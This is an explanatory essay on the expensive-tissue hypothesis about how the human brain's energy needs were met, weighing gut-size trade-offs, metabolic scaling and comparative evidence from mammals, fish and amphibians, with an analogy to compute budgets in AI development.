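# Brain energy costs in evolution and compute limits on artificial intelligence

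## What are the energy budget of a body and the compute budget of an AI developer?

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but takes roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. Its volume is three to four times that of other great apes' brains. Biologists have argued about where the energy for it came from since 1995, when the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler published the expensive-tissue hypothesis. They proposed that a smaller gut offset the energy needs of a larger brain, so the body as a whole needed no more energy than before. Other researchers credit cooking, a higher metabolism or slower growth, and some doubt that energy limited brain size at all. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on computation by computer chips, which is also expensive, and there is a similar dispute over whether a shortage of it will hold AI back. Both disputes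 are about whether something that uses a lot of energy or computation can grow only if something else shrinks.

### Energy at rest and over a whole day

Basal metabolic rate (BMR) is the energy a body uses per day at complete rest, fasted and at a comfortable temperature. It is measured in kilocalories a day or in watts; one watt is about 20.7 kcal a day. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions for measuring it: digestion finished, no activity for 24 to 48 hours, the low point of the daily rhythm (usually on waking), and an air temperature at which the body doesn't need to warm or cool itself. Because these conditions are strict, many studies instead measure resting energy expenditure, which is energy use at rest under looser conditions and is usually slightly higher.

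Total energy expenditure (TEE) is all the energy a body uses in a day:

TEE = resting energy expenditure + activity + digestion

The energy used in digestion is hard to measure, and researchers almost always put it at a tenth of the total. The best method for measuring TEE is doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. After a person drinks it, the heavy hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the heavy oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and hence roughly how much fuel the body burned. Aiello (2025), in *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*, concedes that this technique proved the older estimates "essentially wrong". Those estimates, including some of Aiello's own, started from BMR and added the energy used in each activity.

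Most published figures for the brain's share of the body's energy use refer to the body at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) puts the share at 20–25% of resting metabolism in adult humans, about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 3–4% in most mammals. The brain's share of total energy expenditure (TEE) is smaller, because TEE is larger than resting metabolism. An equation that Aiello reproduces, fitted to doubly labelled water measurements, gives a TEE of about 2,300 kcal a day for a 65-kg twenty-year-old. Using the range of estimates for the brain set out below, the brain's share of that total is between 13% and 22%.

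Authors often confuse the two totals. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, for example, gives the adult brain 415 kcal a day and calls this 23% of total calories. That implies a total of about 1,800 kcal, which is what a grown man uses in a day lying still.

The brain takes a far larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined two kinds of brain scan to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. In boys, the brain used 52.5% of resting metabolism at birth and a peak of 66.3% in childhood. These figures were equivalent to 35.4% and 43.3% of the total daily energy requirement. Older work that Judaš and colleagues cite had put the peak at birth, at 87% of resting metabolism.

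### Why biologists compare animals with a line

A horse has a bigger brain than a mouse. It also has a bigger gut, a bigger heart and a bigger appetite. Across species nearly everything rises with body size, and a trade-off between two organs would be invisible in the raw weights. Biologists therefore fit a line through many species and ask how far each one departs from it. For metabolic rate the usual form is

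metabolic rate = *a* × mass^0.75

The exponent means that energy use rises more slowly than mass. An animal sixteen times as heavy as another uses about eight times the energy, or half as much per kilogram. The constant *a* sets the height of the line. A common textbook value for mammals at rest is 70, with mass in kilograms and energy in kilocalories a day. For a body of 65 kg, 65^0.75 is about 22.9, which gives an expected rate of 1,600 kcal a day, or 78 W. The 65-kg man in Aiello and Wheeler's calculations has a BMR of 90.6 W, which is 1.17 times the expected rate. Biologists compare this ratio of observed to expected, or its logarithm.

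Relative brain size works in the same way: it is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, a review from the 1990s, gives a line for monkeys and apes:

log₁₀(brain mass in grams) = 0.72 × log₁₀(body mass in kilograms) + 1.35

For a 65 kg body, the line gives an expected brain mass of about 450 g. A human brain of 1,300 g is nearly three times that, an excess of 850 g. Compared with the average mammal instead, the excess is about a kilogram, so the amount of "extra" brain to explain depends on the comparison group. The ratio of actual to expected brain size is called the encephalization quotient, and it is a poor guide to intelligence. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) cites an extinct plant-eating dwarf elephant from Sicily with a quotient between 5 and 7, as high as some members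 of the human genus or higher.

Studies disagree about the line itself. *Mammalian BMR allometry* (2004), an analysis of 619 species, found an exponent of 2/3, and Yegian and colleagues found 0.72. If two lines agree for a 5-kg animal, the line with exponent 0.75 is 24% higher at 65 kg than the line with exponent 2/3, so a human whose energy use looks ordinary against the steeper line looks high against the shallower one. Climate also matters. Yegian and colleagues note that mammals living at −10 °C use about 40% more energy at rest than mammals of similar size at 25 °C, so a tropical primate may seem to use little energy merely because the line includes animals from cold places. Aiello's review treats human BMR as normal for a mammal of our mass, whereas Yegian and colleagues, who correct for temperature and body fat, place human resting expenditure well above the line.

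### How much power does a human brain use?

Estimates of the human brain's power use run from about 15 W to about 25 W. The low figure comes from the organ table that Aiello and Wheeler used in 1995, which multiplies a brain mass of 1.3 kg by 11.2 W per kilogram. The high figure comes from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011), which multiplies the average energy use per neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Two other estimates fall between these. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, gives one from an oxygen measurement, and *The atlas of StW 573*, a study of a fossil *Australopithecus* (a small-brained relative of humans), gives one from glucose. The last column of this section's table compares every estimate with the same basal metabolic rate of 90.6 W.

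| Source | Basis of the estimate | kcal a day | Watts | Share of BMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiello (1990s review) | 1.3 kg at 11.2 W per kg | 300 | 15 | 16% |
| *Synapses* | 49 mL of oxygen a minute | 350 | 17 | 19% |
| *Energetic Constraints* | 1.4-kg brain | 415 | 20 | 22% |
| *The atlas of StW 573* | 27% of a BMR of 1,557 kcal | 420 | 20 | 22% |
| Herculano-Houzel | 86 billion neurons at 6 kcal per billion | 516 | 25 | 28% |

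Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from brain mass, since Herculano-Houzel's average human brain weighs 1.51 kg. Most of it comes from energy use per kilogram, which is about 16.6 W in the per-neuron estimate and 11.2 W in the organ table. The 25 W figure is probably too high. Herculano-Houzel's own data put the human brain's oxygen use at 52.8 mL a minute, which converts to only about 18 W. Oxygen use reflects energy release more directly than glucose uptake does, because a brain does not fully burn all the glucose it takes up. A figure between 17 and 20 W seems safest.

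The metabolic rate chosen for brain tissue affects every calculation of trade-offs. If a saving elsewhere in the body exactly covers the energy used by extra brain tissue at 11.2 W per kilogram, the same saving covers about two thirds of the energy used at 16.6 W per kilogram, and the rest has to come from another source.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute means either the calculation that computer chips carry out, counted in arithmetic operations, or their capacity to carry it out. The first is an amount, like kilocalories, and the second is a rate, like watts. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full speed.

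Training builds a model from data. The model is a neural network, in which a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines how an input turns into an output. During training, software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. A developer uses compute for training once per model, but every use of the model requires more compute for inference. The total compute for inference grows with the number of users and with the amount of intermediate working the model generates before it answers.

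A developer's compute budget is the amount of computation that the chips it owns or rents can do over some period. The developer divides this among training, inference for customers, and researchers' experiments, which are mostly smaller runs that test an idea before anyone commits to a large one. An hour of chip time spent on one of these can't be used for the others. A developer also can't save unused chip time for later, whereas a body can store surplus energy as fat.

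### Three ways to fund growth

Suppose an animal has an energy budget *B*, everything apart from the brain uses *R*, and each kilogram of brain uses *c*. The mass of brain *N* that the animal can run is then

*N* = (*B* − *R*) / *c*

and there are only three quantities to change. Reallocation lowers *R*: it funds one use by cutting another within a fixed budget. Budget growth raises *B*. An efficiency gain lowers *c*, and so gets the same result from less energy.

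With the 1995 numbers, *B* is 90.6 W, of which the brain uses 14.6 W and the rest of the body uses 76 W. Doubling the brain by reallocation alone would require cutting the rest of the body's energy use by 19%. Budget growth alone would require a 16% rise in BMR, and an efficiency gain alone would have to halve the energy use of each kilogram of brain. These changes can be combined, and most of the rival explanations of human brain size either combine them or could be extended to do so. A smaller gut is reallocation, and so is slower growth in childhood. A richer food supply that supports a higher TEE is budget growth. Cooking is harder to classify, because it may both raise the energy a body gets from its food and reduce the energy it uses to digest it.

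An AI developer has the same three options. It can move chips from serving customers to training (reallocation), buy or rent more of them (budget growth), or find better methods (efficiency gain). In AI, this efficiency gain is called algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability. The formula is only a sketch here because ability can't be measured in a physical unit such as kilograms.

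The choice of budget for *B* matters. If an animal moves less and spends the saved energy on a larger brain, its BMR rises while its TEE stays the same. This counts as budget growth if *B* is BMR and as reallocation if *B* is TEE. Yegian and colleagues find roughly this pattern in monkeys, which have high resting expenditure, low activity and ordinary total expenditure.

Judaš and colleagues sort the older literature on mammals into three hypotheses about how energy limits brain size. Under the direct metabolic constraint hypothesis, an animal's own metabolic rate limits the size of its brain. Under the expensive-tissue hypothesis, energy saved in other organs allows a larger brain. Under the maternal energy hypothesis, the limit is the energy a mother can supply before and soon after birth. None of the three holds across all groups of mammals, but the reviewers think the maternal energy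 hypothesis is well supported for apes and humans.

### The inference from brains to AI

The argument that would carry the biology over to AI has four steps.

1. Brains are costly. Extra brain tissue adds enough to an animal's energy use to affect its survival or reproduction.
2. The budget was fixed. While the human brain grew, the body's total energy use could not rise to match.
3. Savings elsewhere were therefore necessary. Some other organ or activity had to use less.
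4. AI is in the same position. Compute is costly and its supply is fixed, so more capable AI must take its compute from other uses.

The claim that brains need a lot of energy would be wrong only if extra brain tissue used almost none, and no estimate in the table is close to that low. Even at 15 W, the human brain uses about five times the 3 W that Aiello's review gives for the brain of an average mammal of our mass.

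The assumption of a fixed energy budget is much easier to challenge. Its usual defence comes from life history theory, the study of how organisms divide their resources between growth, survival and reproduction. *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* gives the standard argument that an organism has a limited amount of energy, so what one function uses is not available to another. That is true on any given day, but the budget need not have stayed the same size over two million years, and a larger brain might itself have helped its owner find more food. The premise fails if humans have a higher TEE than an ape of the same size would have, and Aiello's 2025 paper reports that they do. However, measurements on living people cannot show when TEE rose, so a defender can still argue that the brain grew first and the budget later. Food supply is the most obvious limit on the budget,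 but Yegian and colleagues point out that a warm-blooded animal must also get rid of the heat its metabolism produces, which could cap TEE in a hot climate even where food is plentiful.

The third step follows from the first two only if brain tissue did not come to use less energy, so evidence that human neurons use less would undermine it. Failure to find an organ or activity that uses less energy in humans than expected would also weaken it. But a smaller gut in a large-brained animal does not prove that the brain needed the energy saved, because an easily digested diet may shrink the gut whether or not the brain needs that energy. Aiello's review distinguishes a "prime mover", which makes a larger brain advantageous, from a "prime releaser", which removes an obstacle to it, and argues that diet was at least a releaser. That is right only if energy was a binding constraint, meaning a limit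 whose loosening would by itself allow more growth. If larger brains brought no advantage at the time, extra energy would have gone into fat or offspring.

Facts about guts or neurons can't show whether the argument extends from brains to AI. It doesn't extend if developers can keep adding chips while their models improve, or if better algorithms let them do more with the chips they have. It would be supported if the stock of chips had stopped growing and each new training run visibly took computing capacity from experiments or customers. That could happen even if the expensive-tissue hypothesis is wrong, because a developer's budget depends on money, chip production and electricity.

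## Did a smaller gut free the energy for the human brain?

Aiello and Wheeler noted in 1995 that a human brain uses 11.6 W more than the brain of an average mammal of our size, yet in their data the human basal metabolic rate is what one would expect of a 65-kg mammal. Some other part of the body must therefore use less energy than expected.

Until then, the usual explanation was that better food had supplied the extra energy. Aiello, restating the argument in 1997, raised two objections. Hunter-gatherers eat less food a day than smaller-brained primates on poorer diets, and mammals with large brains for their size don't tend to have high metabolic rates. The second objection is stronger, because less food can contain just as much energy if it is richer.

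### The energy balance of a 65-kg man

Five organs use far more energy per kilogram than the body's average: the brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut (the stomach and intestines). Together they make up just under 7% of a man's mass and 68% of his BMR. Aiello and Wheeler compared the mass of each organ in a standard 65-kg man with the mass expected in a primate of that size. For the gut, they fitted this line to monkeys and apes:

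log₁₀(gut mass in kilograms) = 0.853 × log₁₀(body mass in kilograms) − 1.271

The table combines Aiello's organ figures with the expected masses. The expected liver mass is the expected total of 4.45 kg minus the expected masses of the other four organs.

| Organ | Mass (kg) | Expected mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 0.45 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Heart | 0.3 | 0.32 | 32.3 | 9.7 |
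| Kidneys | 0.3 | 0.24 | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Liver | 1.4 | 1.56 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Gut | 1.1 | 1.88 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| *These five organs* | 4.4 | 4.45 | | 61.7 |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Lungs | 0.6 | | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Skin | 5.0 | | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| *Whole body* | 65 | | | 90.6 |

The five organs together weigh almost exactly what they should. Within that total, the brain is 850 g too heavy and the gut 781 g too light, at about 60% of its expected mass. In energy terms:

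extra brain: 0.850 kg × 11.2 W/kg ≈ 9.5 W

missing gut: 0.781 kg × 12.2 W/kg ≈ 9.5 W

The human brain's extra energy use and the saving from a smaller gut are each about a tenth of basal metabolic rate. The liver and heart are slightly lighter than expected and the kidneys slightly heavier, for a net saving of only a little over 1 W.

### Why the gut and not another organ?

Aiello and Wheeler argued that the other organs that use a lot of energy could not have shrunk. The heart has to be big enough to pump blood, and the kidneys big enough to concentrate urine. The liver stores the glucose that keeps the brain supplied without interruption, so a larger brain needs, if anything, a larger liver. However, the standard man's liver is about 10% lighter than expected, which does not fit the argument about the liver well. Muscle is plentiful but uses little energy at rest. Saving 9.5 W would require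 replacing 19 kg of it, or 70% of the total, with tissue that used no energy.

The gut can vary more in size because it depends on diet as well as body size. Leaves and other fibrous foods are bulky and slow to break down, so animals that live on them need large fermenting chambers. Sugary fruit, oily seeds and meat need only a simple stomach and a fairly long small intestine. The proposal is that a better diet allowed a smaller gut, which used less energy, and the body could then run a larger brain on the same BMR. Aiello also argues that an animal with a poor diet and a large gut cannot have a large brain for its size.

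Other primates seemed to follow the same pattern. Aiello and Wheeler calculated how far brain and gut mass each deviated from the expected value in 18 species of monkey and ape, and found a correlation of −0.69 between the deviations. Red howler monkeys, silvered leaf monkeys and siamangs have large guts and small brains, while tufted capuchins, maroon leaf monkeys and lar gibbons have small guts and large brains. The comparisons between close relatives are the most persuasive. Siamangs and lar gibbons belong to the same family, but siamangs spend more time eating leaves than fruit, while lar gibbons spend more time eating fruit.

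A correlation of −0.69 means that differences in gut size account for about half of the variation in brain size in this sample. With only 18 species, the estimate is imprecise, and the usual 95% range runs from about −0.33 to −0.88. Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if every species were independent evidence, when two leaf monkeys may resemble each other because they inherited the same body plan.

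### How firm are the numbers?

The puzzle depends on human BMR being normal for a mammal, and the test for "normal" is loose. The standard man's BMR of 90.6 W is about 13 W above the textbook line for mammals. Aiello and Wheeler could fairly call this normal, since species scatter widely around the line. But the extra brain tissue uses less than 13 W, whether the comparison is with a primate's brain (9.5 W extra) or an average mammal's (11.6 W extra). A higher BMR could therefore supply all the extra energy and still count as normal. Later findings that human metabolism is high for a primate make that possibility harder to dismiss.

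The expected gut mass is probably the least certain figure in the balance. It comes from a line fitted to 22 species, using a published dataset in which Aiello and Wheeler had to correct typesetting errors. A small change in the line would change the saving a lot, because the saving depends on the difference between the expected and actual gut masses. If the expected gut were 20% lighter, at 1.5 kg, the shortfall would halve and the saving would drop to about 5 W.

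Changing the statistical method alone changes the estimated saving. Aiello and Wheeler used reduced major axis regression, which gives a steeper line than ordinary regression. Ordinary regression on the same data would have a slope of about 0.82. If the two lines agree for a 7-kg monkey, the shallower one predicts a human gut of about 1.74 kg, and the saving falls to just under 8 W. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello acknowledged that the early data were thin, calling a set of organ measurements from 2011 "a significant improvement" on what she and Wheeler had used.

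The observed masses come from one reference body, a standard man that radiation-protection specialists compiled in the 1970s, but real people vary. Uy and Laudicina (2021), in *Assessing the role of the pelvic canal in supporting the gut*, measured intestinal volume in CT scans of 92 adults aged 18 to 25. The men averaged 5.4 litres with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the women 4.2 litres with a standard deviation of 0.9. These volumes include the intestines' contents, so they are only a rough guide to tissue mass. But if the mass of men's gut tissue varies in the same proportion, one standard deviation changes its energy use by about 3 W, a third of the amount in question.

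The table also gives the gut exactly the same rate of energy use per kilogram as the liver, so it looks as if a single measurement for the abdominal organs was divided among them by mass. If the gut's own rate is lower, a smaller gut saves less energy than the table implies. The table's rate for the brain may be too low. If the whole brain uses 17 to 20 W, the extra 850 g uses 11 to 13 W, and the energy saved by the smaller gut would cover only about three quarters to seven eighths of that.

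The table also omits 28 kg of bone, fat, blood and other material. The organs and tissues it lists account for 80.8 W of the 90.6 W total, and the omitted 28 kg accounts for the other 9.8 W, which is as large as the saving from the gut. Aiello and Wheeler calculated expected masses only for the five expensive organs, so their balance would not show whether humans depart from the primate pattern in muscle, skin or fat.

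These doubts weaken the exact match more than the finding that the human gut is small. The expected gut mass would have to be more than 40% lower for the standard man's gut to look normal for a primate. A saving of 5 to 10 W is reasonable, but the agreement to a tenth of a watt is partly luck.

### Fossil evidence for a smaller gut

The small gut of living people doesn't show when the gut shrank. Guts don't fossilise, so researchers infer their size from the ribs and pelvis. In the 1990s the evidence seemed to fit together. *Homo ergaster*, the early African form of *Homo erectus*, had a braincase of just over 800 cm³, compared with an average of 469 cm³ for 17 australopithecine skulls. Most of the increase came shortly after 2 million years ago. The best skeleton from the following period, a boy from Nariokotome in Kenya, appeared to have a barrel-shaped chest and a narrow pelvis, while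 australopithecines had a much roomier abdomen. Aiello inferred that the gut had shrunk at about the time the brain grew.

A later reconstruction in *Rib cage anatomy in Homo erectus suggests a recent evolutionary origin* (2020) changed the boy's shape, giving him a short, wide chest that was much deeper from front to back than ours. *Variation in human 3D trunk shape and its functional implications* reports that *Homo erectus* and Neanderthals both had wider lower chests than most people today, and that the pelvis also narrowed between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. A trunk of that shape could have held a gut larger than ours but smaller than an australopithecine's. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* proposes that the gut shrank between about 2.0 and 1.8 million years ago, but not to its present human size.

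It is doubtful, however, that the trunk is a good guide to gut size. López-Rey, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Fossil ribcages of Homo sapiens provide new insights into modern human evolution*, reconstructed the chests of four ancient members of our species and found that chest shape seemed to vary with climate. The two from the warmest places had small, slender chests. A man who lived about 30,000 years ago at Dolní Věstonice, in what is now the Czech Republic, had a chest nearly as large as a Neanderthal's and close in shape to the Nariokotome boy's. The boy was also still growing, so his chest may not represent an adult's.

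The pelvis is no better a guide to gut size. In Uy and Laudicina's scans, gut volume and body weight together explained about a quarter of the variation in the shape of the pelvic inlet (the upper opening of the birth canal) in men, but no detectable variation in women. Uy, Hawks and VanSickle (2020) conclude in *Sexual dimorphism of the relationship between the gut and pelvis in humans* that estimates of gut size from fossil skeletons are "limited and confounded by sexual dimorphism" (differences between the sexes).

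Neanderthals are a further difficulty for this hypothesis because their brains were about as large as ours but their trunks were wide. If a wide trunk means a large gut, Neanderthals supported a large brain without the energy saved by a smaller gut. If it doesn't, a narrow trunk is poor evidence of a small gut in other hominins.

Evidence about diet avoids the problem of trunk shape, but it is indirect. Archaeological sites from around the time of *Homo ergaster* suggest that the species reached carcasses early, while they still had plenty of meat. Early *Homo* bones from Swartkrans in South Africa contain more strontium relative to calcium than australopithecine bones from the same site. Aiello reports two possible explanations, a diet with more roots and tubers or one with more small animals such as hyraxes. Either diet would probably be higher in quality and make a smaller gut plausible,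 but neither is enough to calculate the gut's size.

### Did diet cause brain growth or permit it?

Aiello and Wheeler's energy argument shows at most that diet permitted brain growth, making it a "prime releaser". Diet would also have been a cause, or "prime mover", if animals that hunted, dug up hidden food or remembered where fruit ripened did better with larger brains. Aiello accepts that possibility but argues that a good diet was necessary whatever the cause.

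Aiello's own proposed causes of brain growth start with life on the ground. It meant larger home ranges, which favor a better mental map, and larger groups, which favor social skill. Walking upright freed the hands for finer control. It also narrowed the birth canal, so babies were born less mature and more of their brain growth took place in a stimulating world. The case for these causes rests partly on timing. In Aiello's data, brain size rose soon after 2 million years ago and then stayed roughly level until about 500,000 years ago, so whatever drove the rise must have been particular to that period. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reproduces a newer fossil series that also alternates between standstill and growth, with the first growth starting at 2.0 million years ago. Ben‐Dor and Barkai class the expensive-tissue hypothesis as an explanation of mechanism,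 not of what problem a larger brain solved.

Studies of living primates link diet to brain size, but they don't settle whether the extra energy in richer food permitted larger brains or the search for that food favoured them. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* reports that fruit eaters have larger brains than leaf eaters, after allowing for body size and ancestry, and that measures of social life do not predict brain size. The second finding counts against group size as a cause, which Aiello had relied on. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* also finds that larger brains go with more fruit in the diet, though the correlation is only 0.415. Fruit is both richer than leaves and harder to find, so fruit eaters would have larger brains under either explanation.

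The trade-off itself is ambiguous in the same way. If richer food shrinks the gut and also favours larger brains because it takes skill to obtain, species with larger brains would tend to have smaller guts even if no brain depended on the energy saved. Showing that energy was transferred from gut to brain would require evidence that animals with larger brains did worse when their guts stayed large.

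Aiello describes how such a transfer would work. An individual with a larger brain and an ordinary gut would need more food than its neighbours and would tend to leave fewer offspring. Over generations, selection would keep the two organs in balance. This assumes that food was scarce enough for a 10% difference in resting energy needs to matter.

If tissues compete for energy, living people might show signs of it. Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition*, looked for such signs in 70 young women of South Asian ancestry. They used brain and body scans to estimate how investment in the brain affects investment in lean tissue, which here meant muscle, heart, liver, kidneys and spleen. The estimated effect was −0.41, negative as the hypothesis predicts, but its 95% interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, which includes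 zero. They could not measure the gut because its movement blurs the images. Even a clear result would have been hard to apply to evolution, since childhood nutrition can also make one organ grow at another's expense. The researchers also point out that the 1995 paper did not specify whether the brain drove the change in the gut or the other way round.

When a 2011 study of 100 mammal species found no link between relative brain size and relative gut size, Aiello and Wheeler replied, in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*, that they had meant to explain humans, not mammals in general. Their original paper had already allowed that the energy could have come from savings other than a smaller gut. Limiting the claim to humans is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test. In a single species, the match between the brain's extra 9.5 W and the gut's 9.5 W saving shows that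 a smaller gut could have supplied the energy, but an equal saving in muscle or a 9.5 W rise in BMR could have supplied it equally well.

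## Do larger brains come with smaller guts in other animals?

If brains and guts compete for energy, species with large brains for their size should tend to have small guts. Aiello and Wheeler saw that pattern in 18 monkeys and apes. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (2011), Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler looked for it in a much larger sample. They dissected 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and compared the mass of each organ with brain volume. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, either across all the mammals or among the primates alone. They also did not have smaller hearts, livers or kidneys, but they did have less body fat.

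### Correcting for fat and ancestry

Navarrete and colleagues compared each organ's mass with fat-free body mass because fat can distort the comparison. Suppose two animals have identical organs and 10 kg of lean tissue each, but one also carries 2 kg of fat. In the lines given earlier for monkeys and apes, expected brain mass rises with body mass to the power 0.72 and expected gut mass to the power 0.853. For its total mass, the fatter animal would seem to have a brain 12% too small and a gut 14% too small. In a sample with many such animals, small brains would appear to go with small guts, and this false link could hide a real trade-off.

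The same correction makes the finding about fat more believable. If body mass includes fat, a fat animal has a small brain for its size simply because the fat adds to its mass. That can't explain why the large-brained species in this sample were lean, because brain size was compared with body mass excluding fat.

Aiello and Wheeler had also treated close relatives as independent evidence. Phylogenetic regression corrects for this by using the family tree to estimate how similar two species should be through descent alone, and giving less weight to agreement between close relatives. How much the tree matters is usually estimated from the data as a number called λ. A λ of 0 means that close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and a λ of 1 means that they are as alike as they would be if the trait had changed at random along the branches of the tree.

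According to Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Isler and van Schaik had already reanalysed Aiello and Wheeler's primate data with a family tree and still found a negative link between brain and gut size. The link disappeared only with the larger dataset, so shared ancestry does not explain why the new result differed from the old one.

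The link with fat differs from the trade-off Aiello and Wheeler proposed, because fat uses little energy at rest and losing it would not free much for a brain. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that fat and brains are alternative protections against starvation, since an animal can survive a food shortage by living off its reserves or by being clever enough to keep finding food. Fat is also heavy to carry, which makes it a worse protection for animals that climb or run a lot. A similar pattern exists within at least one species. In *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues (2016) found that female Pacific seaweed pipefish with larger brains stored less fat around their organs.

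### Are mammals in general the right test?

In *Big brains explained*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, Potts (2011) took the result as evidence against the idea that a smaller gut offset the growth of the human brain. Others thought that it had little bearing on humans. A critic quoted by Live Science objected that the paper's importance depended on a hypothesis "about human origins specifically", and Aiello and Wheeler replied with the same objection. Aiello nevertheless told Live Science that there might be no single answer, and that a smaller gut could have combined with more body fat, a different way of moving and other factors.

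The objection is fair for the 77 species that are not primates. It is weaker for the 23 that are, because Aiello and Wheeler had used a correlation across monkeys and apes as evidence. If that correlation does not hold up in a better sample, the argument about humans has to rest on human anatomy alone. But with only 23 species, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.41 to pass the usual test of significance, even before allowing for ancestry. A trade-off as strong as the original −0.69 would probably have shown up, but one of −0.3 could easily have been missed.

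In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (2014), Isler and van Schaik reject the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals or primates but accept that it may explain how humans differ from great apes. Testing that would require detailed data on the body composition of great apes, which they consider lacking.

They also give a reason a comparison across species might miss the trade-off. A smaller gut is most feasible after a drastic change in way of life, such as a switch to much more digestible food. Such changes are rare and tend to separate whole groups of species rather than close relatives. If the switch happened only two or three times in the evolution of the sampled species, a method that discounts similarity between relatives would have only two or three events as evidence.

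Bats and birds don't show the trade-off between brain and gut either, but Isler and van Schaik doubt that flying animals are a good test, since food passes through them very quickly. Among 194 bird species, they found that those with larger brains had smaller breast muscles. Muscle uses little energy at rest, but during take-off or a long migration the flight muscles may compete with the brain for fuel.

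### How differences in food supply can hide a trade-off

Two organs can compete for energy inside every animal and still be large together in the same species. Let *X* be the energy that the brain uses, *Y* the energy that the gut uses, and *T* = *X* + *Y* the total available to both. The variances of these quantities across species obey

Var(*T*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) + 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

and therefore

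Cov(*X*, *Y*) = ½ [Var(*T*) − Var(*X*) − Var(*Y*)]

If every species has the same total, Var(*T*) is zero and the covariance has to be negative, so larger brains go with smaller guts. If totals differ enough between species, the covariance is positive. Similarly, each family has to divide its money between housing and cars, but rich families tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars.

Energy budgets differ between mammals, even after allowing for body size. Isler and van Schaik report that relative brain size and BMR rise together across placental mammals, and that differences in BMR account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates. The lack of correlation between brain and gut size in the 100 species therefore counts against the assumption that mammals with larger brains usually had the same energy budget, but it doesn't prove that brains and guts never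 compete. A better test would compare animals with similar budgets, or measure how the budgets differ.

### Fish, frogs and toads

The cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika are good subjects because closely related species have very different diets, and algae eaters have much longer guts than species that eat animals. Tsuboi and colleagues measured the brains and intestines of 490 fish from 54 species. They allowed for body mass, sex, ancestry and type of diet, and used the depth at which each species lives as a stand-in for metabolic rate, which tends to be lower in deeper water. Fish with longer guts had smaller brains (coefficient −0.013, 95% interval −0.022 to −0.003).

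That effect is statistically significant but tiny. Both measurements are logarithms, so the coefficient means that a fish with a gut twice as long has a brain about 0.9% lighter. If the same relationship held for gut mass in humans, a gut 40% smaller than expected would predict a brain less than 1% larger than expected, but the human brain is nearly three times the expected size. Gut length is also only a rough guide to energy use, because a long gut may be thin.

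There were clearer hints of a link with reproduction in the cichlids. Species with larger brains laid larger eggs and cared for their young for longer, as expected if large-brained young need more energy from their parents. They did not lay fewer eggs, although Tsuboi and colleagues had predicted they would. Depth, which is only an indirect measure of metabolic rate, was not linked to brain size, so there was no sign that a higher metabolic rate had supplied the energy for larger brains.

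The evidence from frogs and toads is contradictory. An early comparison of 30 species found shorter digestive tracts in those with larger brains. Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later weighed the organs of 396 males from 116 species for *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions*. After correcting for body length and ancestry, they found either a positive link or no detectable link between every pair of organs.

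Liao and colleagues did find that brains were smaller where fat and testes were larger, but only when they analysed several tissues together as shares of body mass. Shares have to add up to one, so when one is large the others tend to be small. The researchers used a logarithmic transformation meant for this kind of data, but it does not remove the problem, because the five transformed values for each species have to add up to zero. If they all vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25 even without any biological trade-off.

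Long winters may also cause both smaller brains and larger fat reserves. Some of these species are inactive for most of the year because of the cold, one of them for about 250 days. Species with longer inactive periods had smaller brains, more fat and larger testes for their size. Liao and colleagues tested several possible causal pathways and concluded that fat probably did not affect brain size directly. A long winter favours fat reserves and leaves less of the year in which a larger brain is useful. It also shortens the breeding season, which intensifies competition between males and favours large testes. Brain size and fat could therefore change in opposite directions without one supplying energy for the other.

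Studies within a single species avoid comparing animals with very different ways of life. The Asiatic toad, *Bufo gargarizans*, lives from sea level to above 4,000 metres, and food is probably scarcer and less reliable at higher altitudes. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does brain size of Asiatic toads (Bufo gargarizans) trade-off*, collected 434 toads at 15 sites between 785 and 3,239 metres. Toads from higher sites were smaller and in poorer condition, with smaller brains but larger livers, guts and kidneys for their length.

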